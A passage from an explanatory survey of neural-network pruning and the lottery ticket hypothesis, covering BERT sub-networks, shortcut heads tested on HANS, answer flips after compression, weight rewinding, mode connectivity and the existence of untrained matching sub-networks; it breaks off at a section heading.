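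The sub-network at the peak is called a "super ticket". In the smaller BERT, super tickets kept 87% of the weights on average and raised the average GLUE score from 82.8 to 83.7. In the larger version, they kept 82% and raised the score from 84.1 to 85.1. The gain was largest on tasks with little training data. In the smaller model, the score rose by 3.3 points on RTE, a task like MNLI but with only 2,500 examples, and by 0.4 on QQP, which has 364,000.

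Liang and colleagues tried eight levels and kept the one that did best on a tenth of the development data they later used for the scores. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes gains like these look bigger than they are. On GLUE's separate test set, the smaller model still gained 0.8 points, but they submitted only the seed with the best validation score and compared it with BERT's published result. The paired tests on the development set are better evidence, and there the gains were significant on every task except STS-B in the smaller model.

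Removing a single part can also help newer models. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing one head in layer 15 of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%, while removing a certain head in layer 0 brought performance close to zero. The 16% gain is the best result among many heads and several categories of problem, so it is probably partly due to chance. The drop to near zero is much harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that the heads of a small modern model can differ greatly in importance.

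### The bias-variance explanation

Liang and colleagues explain the three parts of their curve with an old idea from statistics. Suppose that one trains the same network many times on different samples of data and records its predictions for a new example. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is the scatter of the predictions around their average. For squared error,

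expected error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part that no model can predict.

Say the true value is 10 and a large network predicts 8, 12, 9 and 11 in four training runs. The average is right, so the bias is zero, but the variance is 2.5. A slightly smaller network predicts 9, 10, 9 and 10. Its average is 9.5, so its squared bias is 0.25, its variance is 0.25, and its total error is 0.5. A much smaller network might predict 5 every time, which gives it zero variance but a squared bias of 25.

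On this account, the full BERT is like the first network. It can fit any of the tasks, but with a few thousand examples the result depends heavily on chance. Removing the least important parts lowers the variance without changing the bias, so the score rises. Further cuts remove parts that matter a little, and the bias rises by more than the variance falls. Eventually the cuts remove parts the task requires, and bias makes up most of the error. A random cut removes some important parts from the start, which would explain why random sub-networks never improve.

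Several of the account's predictions held up. The gain should be larger with less data, and when Liang and colleagues trained on a random part of a task's examples, the rise and fall became more pronounced. Larger models should tolerate more pruning, and the larger BERT's super tickets were a smaller share of the full model. Results should also vary less between runs. In the larger model, the standard deviation over five seeds fell from 1.17 to 0.72 points on RTE and from 0.61 to 0.20 on MRPC, but it hardly changed on SST-2 (0.17 to 0.16).

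These standard deviations measure only part of the variance in the formula, because the seeds changed the new output layer and other random choices in training but not the training examples. Liang and colleagues also inferred the bias from the scores instead of measuring it. Their data fit the explanation well, but would also fit a simpler one in which some heads are mildly harmful when training data is scarce.

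A test on a newer model appears to support the account. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, rephrased questions in several ways and had Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, answer each version without random sampling. They calculated the share of versions that received the most common answer. This share averaged 23.8% for the full model and 55.9% after they removed 32% of the weights.

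This measures whether the model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. When asked about the largest planet, the full model gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers. The pruned model answered "the largest planet is the sun" in six versions out of ten. Flouro and Chadwick acknowledge that a model can become more consistent by settling on a wrong answer, and recommend reporting accuracy as well.

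The measurements are also uneven. Agreement was 51.8% at 15% sparsity, 55.9% at 32%, 46.4% at 46% and 51.4% at 62%, which does not look like a single clear peak. In a separate test with 50 questions of each kind, agreement rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% on school mathematics and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on factual questions. At each stage, Flouro and Chadwick also trained the pruned model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Perplexity fell from 35.9 to 28.4 at 32% sparsity, which suggests that this extra training taught the model something. Without a full-size model that received the same training, nobody can tell how much of the gain in consistency came from the smaller size. Flouro and Chadwick work for a company that is seeking a patent on the method.

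### Why the first three studies seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues found that random sub-networks fail where chosen ones succeed. Prasanna and colleagues found that random ones do almost as well, and Liang and colleagues found that chosen ones have an advantage only in some cases. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what each group removed, how much of it they removed, and what they counted as success.

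The unit of pruning makes the biggest difference. Prasanna and colleagues' table shows this because the model, tasks and criterion were the same for both kinds of pruning. Random selection lowered the MNLI score by 8 points when the units were weights and by 1 point when they were heads and blocks. On CoLA, the drops were 38 and 8 points. A plausible reason is that removing half of the weights at random almost certainly damages every head and block, while removing some of the heads leaves the others intact. Since most heads have low importance, there is a good chance that enough useful ones remain. Each layer of BERT also adds its output to its input, so the signal can pass around a missing part.

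The two studies that removed heads got different results because their sub-networks differed in size. Prasanna and colleagues' sub-networks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights. Liang and colleagues found the clearest advantage for the important heads when more than that remained, and they argue that the earlier study looked only at the range where the curves have met. That would also explain why the choice of heads made so little difference in Prasanna and colleagues' study, since even the chosen sub-network had already lost parts that mattered.

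Prasanna and colleagues pruned until the score fell to 90% of the full model's, so their good sub-networks had lost performance before retraining. On MNLI, the good sub-network scored 76 at that point, almost exactly 90% of the full model's 84. Liang and colleagues stopped at the highest score, which occurs after much less pruning. Chen and colleagues looked for the sparsest sub-network that still matched the full model within the noise. By that standard, "all tickets are winning" in Prasanna and colleagues' title is generous. Their good sub-networks of heads and blocks mostly scored slightly below the full model, so the random ones roughly matched sub-networks that had already lost some performance.

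The three studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Which parts are pruned matters little after very light pruning, because almost nothing important has been removed, and it also matters little after very heavy pruning. It matters at the levels in between, over a wide range for weights and a narrow one for attention heads.

Adewuyi and colleagues found that many random masks worked in their reinforcement-learning experiment, and they contrast this with the lottery ticket work's emphasis on a single special sub-network. Their masks removed no weights, though, so the result does not contradict Chen and colleagues.

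### Equal scores on one test, unequal scores on another

All three studies judged a sub-network on the task it was trained for. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) asked whether sub-networks that agree on that task also agree elsewhere. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then froze it. To prune it, they used gradient descent to learn a mask over its heads and feed-forward blocks that kept the sub-network's answers on MNLI as close as possible to the full model's. They replaced each removed part with its average output, and repeated the search with 12 random seeds, each of which could give a different mask for the same frozen model.

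The second test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes reliance on shortcuts. In MNLI, a sentence often follows from another when the two share most of their words, so a model can score well by looking for shared words. HANS contains pairs where this shortcut fails. "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran". A model that relies on shared words gets almost all such pairs wrong.

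At 50% sparsity, all 12 sub-networks scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on the "if" sentences in HANS ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. They also did badly on different types of sentence. One scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences and 19.5% on the sentences with swapped roles, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%.

The "if" sentences are an extreme case, because the full BERT got only 33.0% of them right, so some sub-networks did better than the model they came from. RoBERTa gives a cleaner picture since the full model handles these sentences well:

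| Test | Full RoBERTa | Worst of 12 sub-networks | Best of 12 sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| HANS, swapped roles | 99.4 | 46.0 | 87.0 |
| HANS, extra phrase with a preposition | 93.2 | 52.2 | 86.4 |
| HANS, "if" sentences | 83.1 | 45.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS, sentence inside a verb such as "believed" | 72.6 | 42.3 | 75.6 |

The spread is under 2 points on MNLI and more than 30 points on every HANS test.

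In this study, 50% sparsity means that half of the parts were removed, not half of the weights. The search removed only attention heads, and the feed-forward blocks it kept hold about two thirds of the weights in BERT's layers, so removing half of the parts took away less than a fifth of the weights. The super tickets of Liang and colleagues, which did better than the full model on ordinary tests, had lost about as large a share of their weights.

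At 70% sparsity, the BERT sub-networks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI, compared with 83% for the full model, but nearly all of them failed completely on the HANS sentences. As Bhaskar and colleagues removed more parts, accuracy on HANS fell fairly smoothly, and no sub-network sparser than 30% matched the full model on those sentences.

### The nine shared heads

Bhaskar and colleagues considered two explanations for the differences. The first was that BERT contains separate, competing sub-networks, some using shortcuts and others following sentence structure, and that each pruning run happens to find one or the other. Researchers had explained some results on small artificial tasks this way. If this were true here, the sub-networks that fail on HANS should share few heads with those that do better.

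Nine attention heads appeared in all 12 sub-networks at 50% sparsity and in all 12 at 70%. Twelve random masks at 70% sparsity would share almost no heads (144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008 on average). Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend to words that occur in both sentences, which a model needs to do to use the word-overlap shortcut. The nine heads also appeared in sub-networks from early in fine-tuning, before the model could handle HANS at all.

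The competing sub-networks explanation also predicts that a model should need fewer parts once it learns the real rule. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the smallest sub-network that came within 3 points of the full model at each stage of fine-tuning. For MNLI its size stayed about the same, but for HANS it grew as the model improved. This instead fits their second explanation, in which the model first learns simple features such as repeated words and later adds heads that use these features to determine things such as who did what to whom.

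Removing the core heads from the full model one at a time lowered MNLI accuracy by at most 2.3 points. But removing head 0 of layer 4 cut accuracy on the swapped-roles sentences from 86.7% to 45.4%. Removing three of the core heads together cut it to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy was still 80.4%. The model needs the core heads to solve these sentences, though the core heads cannot solve them on their own.

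On this account, sub-networks of equal size differ because pruning keeps the core, which MNLI needs, and fills the remaining places with heads that matter little for MNLI. Small accidents in the search decide which of these heads stay, and each may be needed for some other kind of sentence. Prasanna and colleagues' unstable heads are consistent with this. Their study measured performance only on the development set, and heads that are interchangeable there need not be interchangeable on other data.

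A flat pruning curve can hide such differences because an average gives rare cases little weight. Suppose a model can solve every example in a test, using shortcuts for 96% of them and needing the additional heads only for the other 4%. A sub-network that loses all those heads loses at most 4 points, and one that keeps half of them might lose 2. On a test made entirely of the rare cases, the same two sub-networks could score 0% and 50%. A threshold found on one test, such as an essential sparsity for MNLI, is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model one can remove before it fails on another.

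The result held on a second task, QQP, where eight heads appeared in every sub-network and five of them were also in the MNLI core. It was less clear in GPT-2, a model that generates text. At 40% sparsity, its sub-networks scored 78.7% to 80.3% on MNLI and 17.8% to 36.3% on the "if" sentences. The average on the "if" sentences rose from 26.9% at 40% sparsity to 33.9% at 60%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for recognizing contradictions, which would make heavily pruned versions more likely to reject an inference. They warn against applying their results to models with 7 billion weights or more, which may learn to generalize differently.

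### Answers that change while the average stays put

Sub-networks can also differ from the full model on individual answers within one test. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) trained 30 copies of BERT without pruning and 30 copies for each combination of eight pruning methods and five sparsities, on four text datasets. They took each group's most common answer to every test example and counted the examples on which the pruned and unpruned groups disagreed. Because each answer is a vote of 30 networks, chance differences between runs mostly cancel out.

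On SNLI, a sentence-pair task like MNLI, the results for two of the methods were:

| Weights removed | Disagreement, iterative magnitude pruning with fine-tuning | Disagreement, random pruning before training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 8% |
| 50% | 6% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% | 32% |
| 90% | 16% | 66% |

The 66% is what we would expect from networks that give the same answer to every example in a test with three roughly equal classes. At 50% sparsity, models pruned with the other six methods gave different answers from the unpruned models on 5% to 13% of examples. Tropeano and colleagues consider the loss of average accuracy at that sparsity tolerable for most methods. The disagreements are concentrated in longer texts with harder words, and in the training examples that most influence what a model learns.

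Tropeano and colleagues also found that accuracy falls much further on these examples than on the test as a whole. That is close to true by definition, since examples on which the two groups agree can contribute little to a change in accuracy. It is more informative to compare the number of answers that change with the change in average accuracy. If pruning turns 7% of the answers from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point, although 13% of the answers have changed.

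Researchers call answers that switch between right and wrong "flips", and two papers from late 2026 study them in current models. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) examines mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each word. Here too, small net changes in the score after removing or merging experts hid many flips in both directions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates the rate of flips to the divergence between the original and compressed models' predicted probabilities, which can be measured without knowing the right answers. According to work it cites, such a measure tracks how many answers change but not whether they get better or worse, so it cannot replace a test of accuracy.

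Researchers can also make sub-networks differ on purpose. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) describes masks that give Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, different personalities from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. The unpruned model answers as an outgoing type, and one of the masks makes it answer as an introverted one. The masks lowered scores on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by 1.6% at most, so the sub-networks would score almost the same on those tests even though they behave quite differently in conversation.

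Changing the test does not always reveal a spread in performance. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) removed experts from a mixture-of-experts model to make a smaller model that only translates. The researchers used a single translation benchmark to choose which experts to keep, yet performance on texts from specialized fields declined along much the same curve as on the benchmark. A sub-network selected for translating out of English was also still good at translating into it. These results probably differ from those on HANS because translating specialized texts draws on mostly the same abilities as translating ordinary ones, whereas HANS consists of sentences chosen because the usual shortcut fails on them.

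## When a sparse sub-network can be trained to match the full model

To match the full model, a sub-network needs a good mask and starting weights from which training can reach a good solution. In all but the smallest networks, the random weights at the start of training are not good enough. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) repeated the lottery ticket experiment on ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and on a Transformer trained to translate English into German. The experiment removed between 50% and 98% of the weights and trained the rest from their original starting values. At every sparsity, these sub-networks did worse than equally sparse networks pruned gradually during training. One gradually pruned ResNet-50 reached 76.5% accuracy with 80% of its weights removed, against 76.7% for the full network. So a sparse ResNet-50 can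 perform about as well as the full network, but training it from the beginning does not reach that performance.

### Rewinding to a point early in training

In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed the procedure by resetting the surviving weights after pruning to their values at step k of training instead of step 0. Their revised hypothesis is that if the full network trains to accuracy a in T steps, there is a step k much smaller than T, and a mask m with few ones, for which the sub-network m ⊙ W_k reaches at least accuracy a in at most T − k further steps.

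Rewinding to a point shortly after the start of training was enough for sub-networks to match the full model. On the two CIFAR-10 networks where Frankle and Carbin had needed special learning rates, the sub-networks beat the full network when rewound to step 100 (VGG-19) or step 500 (ResNet-18, 1.4 passes over the training data). On ImageNet, ResNet-50 rewound to pass 4 of 90 and Inception-v3 rewound to pass 6 of 171 matched their full accuracy with 70% of the weights removed in one cut, and SqueezeNet rewound to pass 10 of 150 did so with 50% removed. ResNet-50 still matched its full accuracy with 80% removed when it was pruned iteratively and rewound to pass 6. The same sub-networks lost accuracy after any amount of pruning if they started from step 0 or from new random weights.

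Frankle and colleagues suspected that a pruned network is especially sensitive to noise at the start of training, when one bad step at a high learning rate can send it off course. To test this, they trained copies of the same sub-network on differently ordered data and measured how far apart the final weights were. On Lenet, copies of a winning ticket ended up 2.8 times closer together than copies of a random sub-network. On ResNet-18 at the standard learning rate, where the procedure had failed, the ticket's copies ended up as far apart as the random sub-network's. Raising the learning rate gradually, as Frankle and Carbin had done, made the ticket's copies 3.9 times closer. Both repairs therefore seem to work by getting the network past its sensitive phase.

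### The instability test

The distance between two networks' weights is a crude measure of their similarity, because networks with very different weights can behave alike. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) instead measured the error along the straight line between the weights of the two trained copies.

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
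2. Train both copies to the end with the same settings, but show them the data in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images.
3. Mix the final weights W₁ and W₂ into networks αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for 30 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error of each.
4. Take the highest error on this line and subtract the average error of the two copies.

The result is the network's instability at step k. If it is about zero, the two copies are linearly mode connected, meaning that error stays low along the straight line between them. (A mode is a low-error solution.) Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable if its instability was below 2 percentage points.

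The loss can rise on the line between two good settings of a network's weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its output should equal its input, so that the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but halfway between them is (0, 0), which always outputs zero and has a loss of 1. The settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) also have zero loss, and the loss on the line between them never exceeds 0.016, so they are in the same low-loss region. Training is stable if it reliably ends in the same region.

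In the networks that Frankle and colleagues tested, stability set in early:

| Network | Full network stable from | Sub-network stable from | Accuracy lost by sub-network rewound to step 0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | the start | the start | 0.1 |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) | 3.2 |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | 2.8 |
| ResNet-50 | pass 18 (20%) | pass 5 (5.5%) | 2.4 |
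| Inception-v3 | pass 28 (16%) | pass 6 (3.5%) | 2.4 |

The sub-networks were about as sparse as a sub-network could be and still match the full model, with 3.5% of the weights left in Lenet, 16.8% in ResNet-20 and 1.5% in VGG-16. Frankle and Carbin had mistakenly called ResNet-20 "ResNet-18".

For every network but Lenet, copies made at step 0 ended up in different regions, and the error along the line between them rose to that of random guessing. The sub-networks began to match the full network at about the rewinding step where they became stable. The pruned ResNet-50 rewound to step 0 reached 73.7% accuracy, hardly better than with a random mask (73.1%) or new starting weights (73.4%). When Frankle and colleagues lowered the learning rate of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 or raised it gradually, the sub-networks were stable and matched the full network from step 0. Sub-networks with random masks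 or new random weights never matched it at these sparsities at any rewinding step, and outside Lenet they were never stable.

Copies made later also have fewer steps left to drift apart, which could by itself make them look more stable. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained some copies for the full number of steps from every starting point, restarting the learning rate schedule. These copies were as unstable as those trained only for the remaining steps.

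They also tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 across the whole range of sparsities. When ResNet-20 keeps more than 80% of its weights, even a randomly pruned version matches the full network. When it keeps between 13.4% and 80%, only iterative magnitude pruning finds sub-networks that match. Below 13.4%, that method also fails at every rewinding step they tried. For VGG-16, the two thresholds are 16.8% and 1.2%. These results fit the pattern in BERT, where the choice of weights matters most at intermediate sparsities.

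In ResNet-20, stability and matching go together only when between 13.4% and 51.2% of the weights are left. A lightly pruned network can match without being stable, because it still has enough weights for many good solutions to exist. Below 13.4%, stability still lowers the error, but not enough to match the full model.

*The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) found the same link between stability and accuracy when adapting tickets from shallower ResNets to one with 32 layers. On the line between the weights of two trained copies, accuracy dropped by up to 8.7% for a ticket from a 20-layer network and up to 69.7% for one from a 14-layer network, and the second ticket was also less accurate. None of this proves that stability causes the accuracy. Rewinding to a later step also starts the sub-network from partly trained weights, and these experiments do not separate the two effects.

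### What the mask contributes to the next round

Iterative pruning chooses the mask from weights at the end of training but applies it to weights from near the beginning. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) investigated why this works. They used ResNets with 18, 20 and 50 layers on three image datasets and removed 20% of the remaining weights per round.

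We can treat a network's weights as the coordinates of a point in space. Removing a weight fixes its coordinate at zero, so the sub-network can move only within a slice of that space. With three weights, removing one leaves a plane and removing two leaves a line. Each trained network also has a low-error region around it. This region contains every setting of the weights that performs as well as the trained network, within the noise between runs, and is connected to it by a straight line along which error stays low.

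Paul and colleagues measured the error along the straight line in weight space between the trained sub-networks of successive pruning rounds. At higher sparsities, the error stayed low along the line whenever both sub-networks matched the full network, and rose once one no longer did. They conclude that the mask identifies a slice that passes through the low-error region of the previous round. The mask does not specify where in the slice the good solutions are, so retraining still has to find them.

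In the early rounds, the network stayed inside the region when the smallest 20% of its weights were set to zero, even before retraining. In later rounds, pruning moved it outside the region and retraining brought it back. In the round where the pruned network failed to match the full model, it remained outside after retraining.

Retraining starts from the rewinding point, though, where the network has barely begun to learn, and it could end at a worse solution elsewhere in the slice. To see why it does not, Paul and colleagues measured how far the new mask shifts the rewound weights, then shifted the previous round's rewound weights by the same distance in a random direction and trained them. Whenever pruning succeeded, the shifted network also ended up connected to the previous solution. Training from a good rewinding point therefore returns to the same region after a disturbance as large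 as the one the next cut causes. This requirement is stricter than stability to the order of the data.

Returning to the same region matters less in the first round. The full network is not yet stable at the rewinding steps used, and the first sub-network sometimes ended up in a different region. It still matched the full model because 80% of the weights were left. In a much sparser network, other good solutions are hard to find without knowing where they are. The regions can also shift gradually from round to round. On ImageNet, each matching sub-network was connected to the next, but the first was not connected to the last.

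*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a complementary description based on each layer's top singular vectors, the directions that the layer amplifies most. In a VGG network, magnitude pruning preserved many more of these directions than random pruning did at the same sparsity in each layer. In the early layers, the directions also developed during retraining much as they had in the full network. The agreement was poor in the deeper layers, so these directions cannot be all that the mask preserves.

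### Why one large cut fails

How much one can cut in a round depends on how flat the low-error region is. Paul and colleagues adapted a result by Larsen and colleagues about when a random slice hits such a region. Suppose that a trained network has D weights left and that the loss around it is quadratic. The region is then an ellipsoid with radius

r_i = √(2ε/λ_i)

along direction i, where ε is the tolerated rise in the loss and λ_i is the curvature in that direction. Flat directions have long radii. Removing a share f of the weights moves the network some distance R and leaves a slice with (1 − f)D dimensions. If the slice is randomly oriented, it almost certainly passes through the region when

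f < (1/D) Σ r_i² / (R² + r_i²),

and almost certainly misses it when f is clearly larger. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its radius is much longer than R and nearly 0 if it is much shorter. The right-hand side is therefore roughly the share of directions that are flat on the scale of the cut.

Suppose that removing the smallest 20% of the weights moves the network a distance of 1, and that half of the directions have a radius of 5 and the other half a radius of 0.1. The limit is then 49%, so the 20% cut succeeds. If the weights are normally distributed, removing the smallest 80% moves the network about nine times as far. This lowers the limit to 12%, so the 80% cut fails.

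Seven rounds that each remove 20% of the remaining weights remove almost as much in total, 79%, but each round changes the network only a little. Retraining between rounds also creates new small weights to remove. Without it, the first cut would leave a gap around zero, and the next 20% would all be larger than those already removed. With normally distributed weights, this second cut would remove about six times as much squared magnitude as it would if retraining had restored the original distribution.

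Paul and colleagues found that rewinding the weights restores many small weights. So does learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights but repeats the whole learning-rate schedule. Fine-tuning at a low, fixed learning rate restores far fewer, and its networks stop matching the full model at a lower sparsity than those from either rewinding method.

To test the formula, they estimated the curvatures of trained sub-networks and tried cuts of 10% to 90% at several rounds. For random cuts, the formula predicted well which sizes would still give a matching sub-network. Magnitude pruning could go slightly beyond the formula's limit because small weights tend to lie along flat directions, whereas the formula assumes a random slice. The region also became sharper as the network became sparser, so the limit fell from round to round. By this explanation, iterative pruning stops producing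 matching sub-networks when even a 20% cut exceeds the limit, and smaller cuts near the end should allow somewhat more pruning.

This account also helps in choosing how much to prune in each round. Early rounds can remove more than 20% of the remaining weights, so Paul and colleagues made the largest cut that kept the training loss low along the line from the current network to its pruned version, with a minimum of 20%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 then reached 9% density in 7 rounds instead of 11 with no loss of accuracy, which saved about a third of the compute. The saving was smaller on ImageNet, because the best early cuts were close to 20%.

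### Pretraining as the early phase

These experiments all used image networks that started from random weights. Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of language network) that start from random weights also seem to need rewinding. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) used rewinding for most of its language and reinforcement-learning experiments, and *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) cites later work that also used it to find tickets in Transformers.

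Chen and colleagues suggested that training before the rewinding point is a kind of pretraining, which prepares the network for pruning and can use a different task from the rest of training. If so, a pretrained language model should already have winning tickets at the start of fine-tuning. BERT fits this prediction, since its tickets start from the pretrained weights and rewinding to a later point in training did not notably improve them.

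A more direct test is whether fine-tuning is stable. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and saved it at several stages. It then fine-tuned two copies from each stage on MNLI and two on SST-2, and measured performance along the straight line between the weights of each pair. After 6,250 steps of pretraining, performance no longer dropped along the line. BERT's pretraining ran for a million steps, so the model became stable very early, as the image networks had.

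However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in a small set of separate regions instead of a single one. Models in different regions can generalize differently to unusual examples in tests of inference, paraphrase and grammar. Reordering the neurons to line up the models did not merge the regions.

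Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured stability more finely by training two copies of a network on identical data in an identical order, after slightly changing the weights of one. Early in training from random weights, changing a single weight led the copies to different solutions, so the sensitivity does not come only from random data order. Pretrained networks stayed stable under changes orders of magnitude larger. But their stability varied greatly between tasks, and for some language models more pretraining reduced it, which would not be expected if pretraining were just a long early phase of training.

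BERT's winning tickets are much sparser for some tasks than for others. Chen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's highest ticket sparsity and properties such as the number of training examples. Differences in stability between tasks might explain this variation better, but neither group measured both stability and ticket size on the same tasks.

The formula of Paul and colleagues may also explain why Adewuyi and colleagues could train a random 1% of a language model's weights and match the performance of training all of them. The other weights kept their pretrained values, so the slice passed through the pretrained model. If a good solution lies close to that model, R is small, so nearly every direction counts as flat and even a slice with few dimensions meets the low-error region. Setting 99% of the weights to zero would move the model far from its pretrained state.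 Adewuyi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their estimate that this kind of training changes the model in few independent directions.

### Training the pruned network from scratch

A more basic objection is that the original weights may not matter at all. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared fine-tuning a pruned network's trained weights with training the same network from scratch, starting from new random weights. Because a smaller network needs less compute per pass over the data, the paper also tried training from scratch for longer, to bring the total compute closer to that of the full network.

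For structured pruning, training the smaller network from scratch generally worked as well as fine-tuning it, or better. For example, after one method had removed whole channels from ResNet-34, fine-tuning gave 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet and training from scratch gave 73.0%. Liu and colleagues concluded that such pruning is useful mainly for finding a good architecture, meaning how many channels or layers to keep.

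They also tested unstructured pruning, and attributed their disagreement with Frankle and Carbin to the learning rate. They removed 95% of the weights from VGG-16 in one step, then trained the remaining network from either its original starting weights or new random ones. At a low learning rate, the original weights led to 92.6% accuracy and the random ones to 91.8%. At the usual rate, ten times higher, the results were 93.2% and 93.1%. The original weights had a clear advantage only at the low rate, where both networks were less accurate.

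The instability test resolves much of this objection. At the high learning rate, VGG-16 is not yet stable at step 0, so the original starting weights give no advantage, as expected. Liu and colleagues did not try rewinding the weights to a later step, which restores the advantage without lowering the learning rate.

The amount of pruning also matters. New random weights are enough for VGG-19 only up to 80% sparsity. In a comparison that used a gradually rising learning rate, Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-19's winning tickets matched the full network at up to 99% sparsity. The much smaller ResNet-18 lost accuracy at far lower sparsity when it started from new random weights.

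Liu and colleagues had already found an exception on ImageNet. With 60% of its convolutional weights removed individually, ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning but 74.9% when trained from scratch, even with twice as many passes over the data. Gale and colleagues extended this comparison to sparsities of up to 98% and to the Transformer. Training from scratch for twice as long helped but never closed the gap, which widened as the networks became sparser. They think the earlier success with random weights was due to moderate sparsities and fairly easy tasks, and limit this conclusion to unstructured pruning.

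*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes the result for structured pruning as well. It argues that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned networks at too low a learning rate, and reports that with a better schedule the fine-tuned ResNet-34 beats the one trained from scratch. The better schedules ran for 90 passes over the data, compared with Liu and colleagues' 20, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

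Xu and colleagues compared pruning pretrained language models with training from scratch and found that the kept weights matter at moderate sparsity. The advantage of keeping them almost vanished only after heavy layer pruning, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues would expect.

### The cost of finding a ticket

Even if matching sub-networks exist, finding them takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated training runs. For a language model with billions of weights, rewinding to an early point in pretraining would mean repeating almost all of the pretraining in every round of pruning.

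If the search starts from the finished pretrained weights, each round needs only fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues searched using the hidden-word task, each round took 10,000 training steps, a tenth of what they counted as one pass over the data. Reaching 70% sparsity took roughly 12 rounds, or little more than one pass. The resulting mask can also work for many tasks, so the search need not be repeated for each one.

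*Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) describes another remedy, "early-bird" tickets, in which researchers prune the network early in training and train only the sub-network from then on. Other researchers search for the mask using a small, carefully chosen part of the data. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) lists both approaches but still describes iterative magnitude pruning as computationally demanding.

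SNIP finds a sub-network with less computation by pruning before training starts, using a single batch of data to estimate how much the loss depends on each weight. In Frankle and colleagues' comparison on VGG-19, it did better than giving a ticket new random weights but worse than the ticket itself. Reusing a mask with different random starting weights ordinarily fails. However, according to *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025), earlier work had shown that for some networks the mask can be reused without loss of accuracy after reordering the neurons to match the new network. This avoids a search for the second network, but the first still needs all the rounds of training and pruning.

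Jang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues retrained their large language models without rewinding, so their results do not test whether such models contain winning tickets in Chen and colleagues' sense.

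## How small a matching sub-network can be

The smallest matching sub-network that iterative magnitude pruning finds may not be the smallest that exists. A search for a smaller one could fail because there is none, because no practical procedure can find it, or because training doesn't bring it up to the full model's performance. Most theoretical results concern only whether small sub-networks exist that already work with their random starting weights, without training.

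### Sub-networks that need no training

In 2019, Ramanujan and colleagues used a method called edge-popup to train a network without changing its random weights. The method gives every weight a score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training changes the scores, and therefore which weights the network uses. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), this method found a sub-network of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

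The strong lottery ticket hypothesis generalizes this result. It holds that a large enough random network contains a sub-network that performs as well as a trained network, without any training. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. Take any target network f with l layers of width d, whose layers never lengthen the vectors that pass through them. With high probability, a random network with 2l layers and enough width has a sub-network g such that

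|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1.

The sub-network has about as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor, but the random network that contains it has to be much larger. Its width grows roughly as d⁵l²/ε², where d is the target's width, l is its depth and ε is the allowed error, so doubling the target's width makes the random network 32 times as wide. In the proof, two random weights in sequence approximate each target weight, and both have to be close to the right values. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being close enough, a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

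### Adding up random numbers

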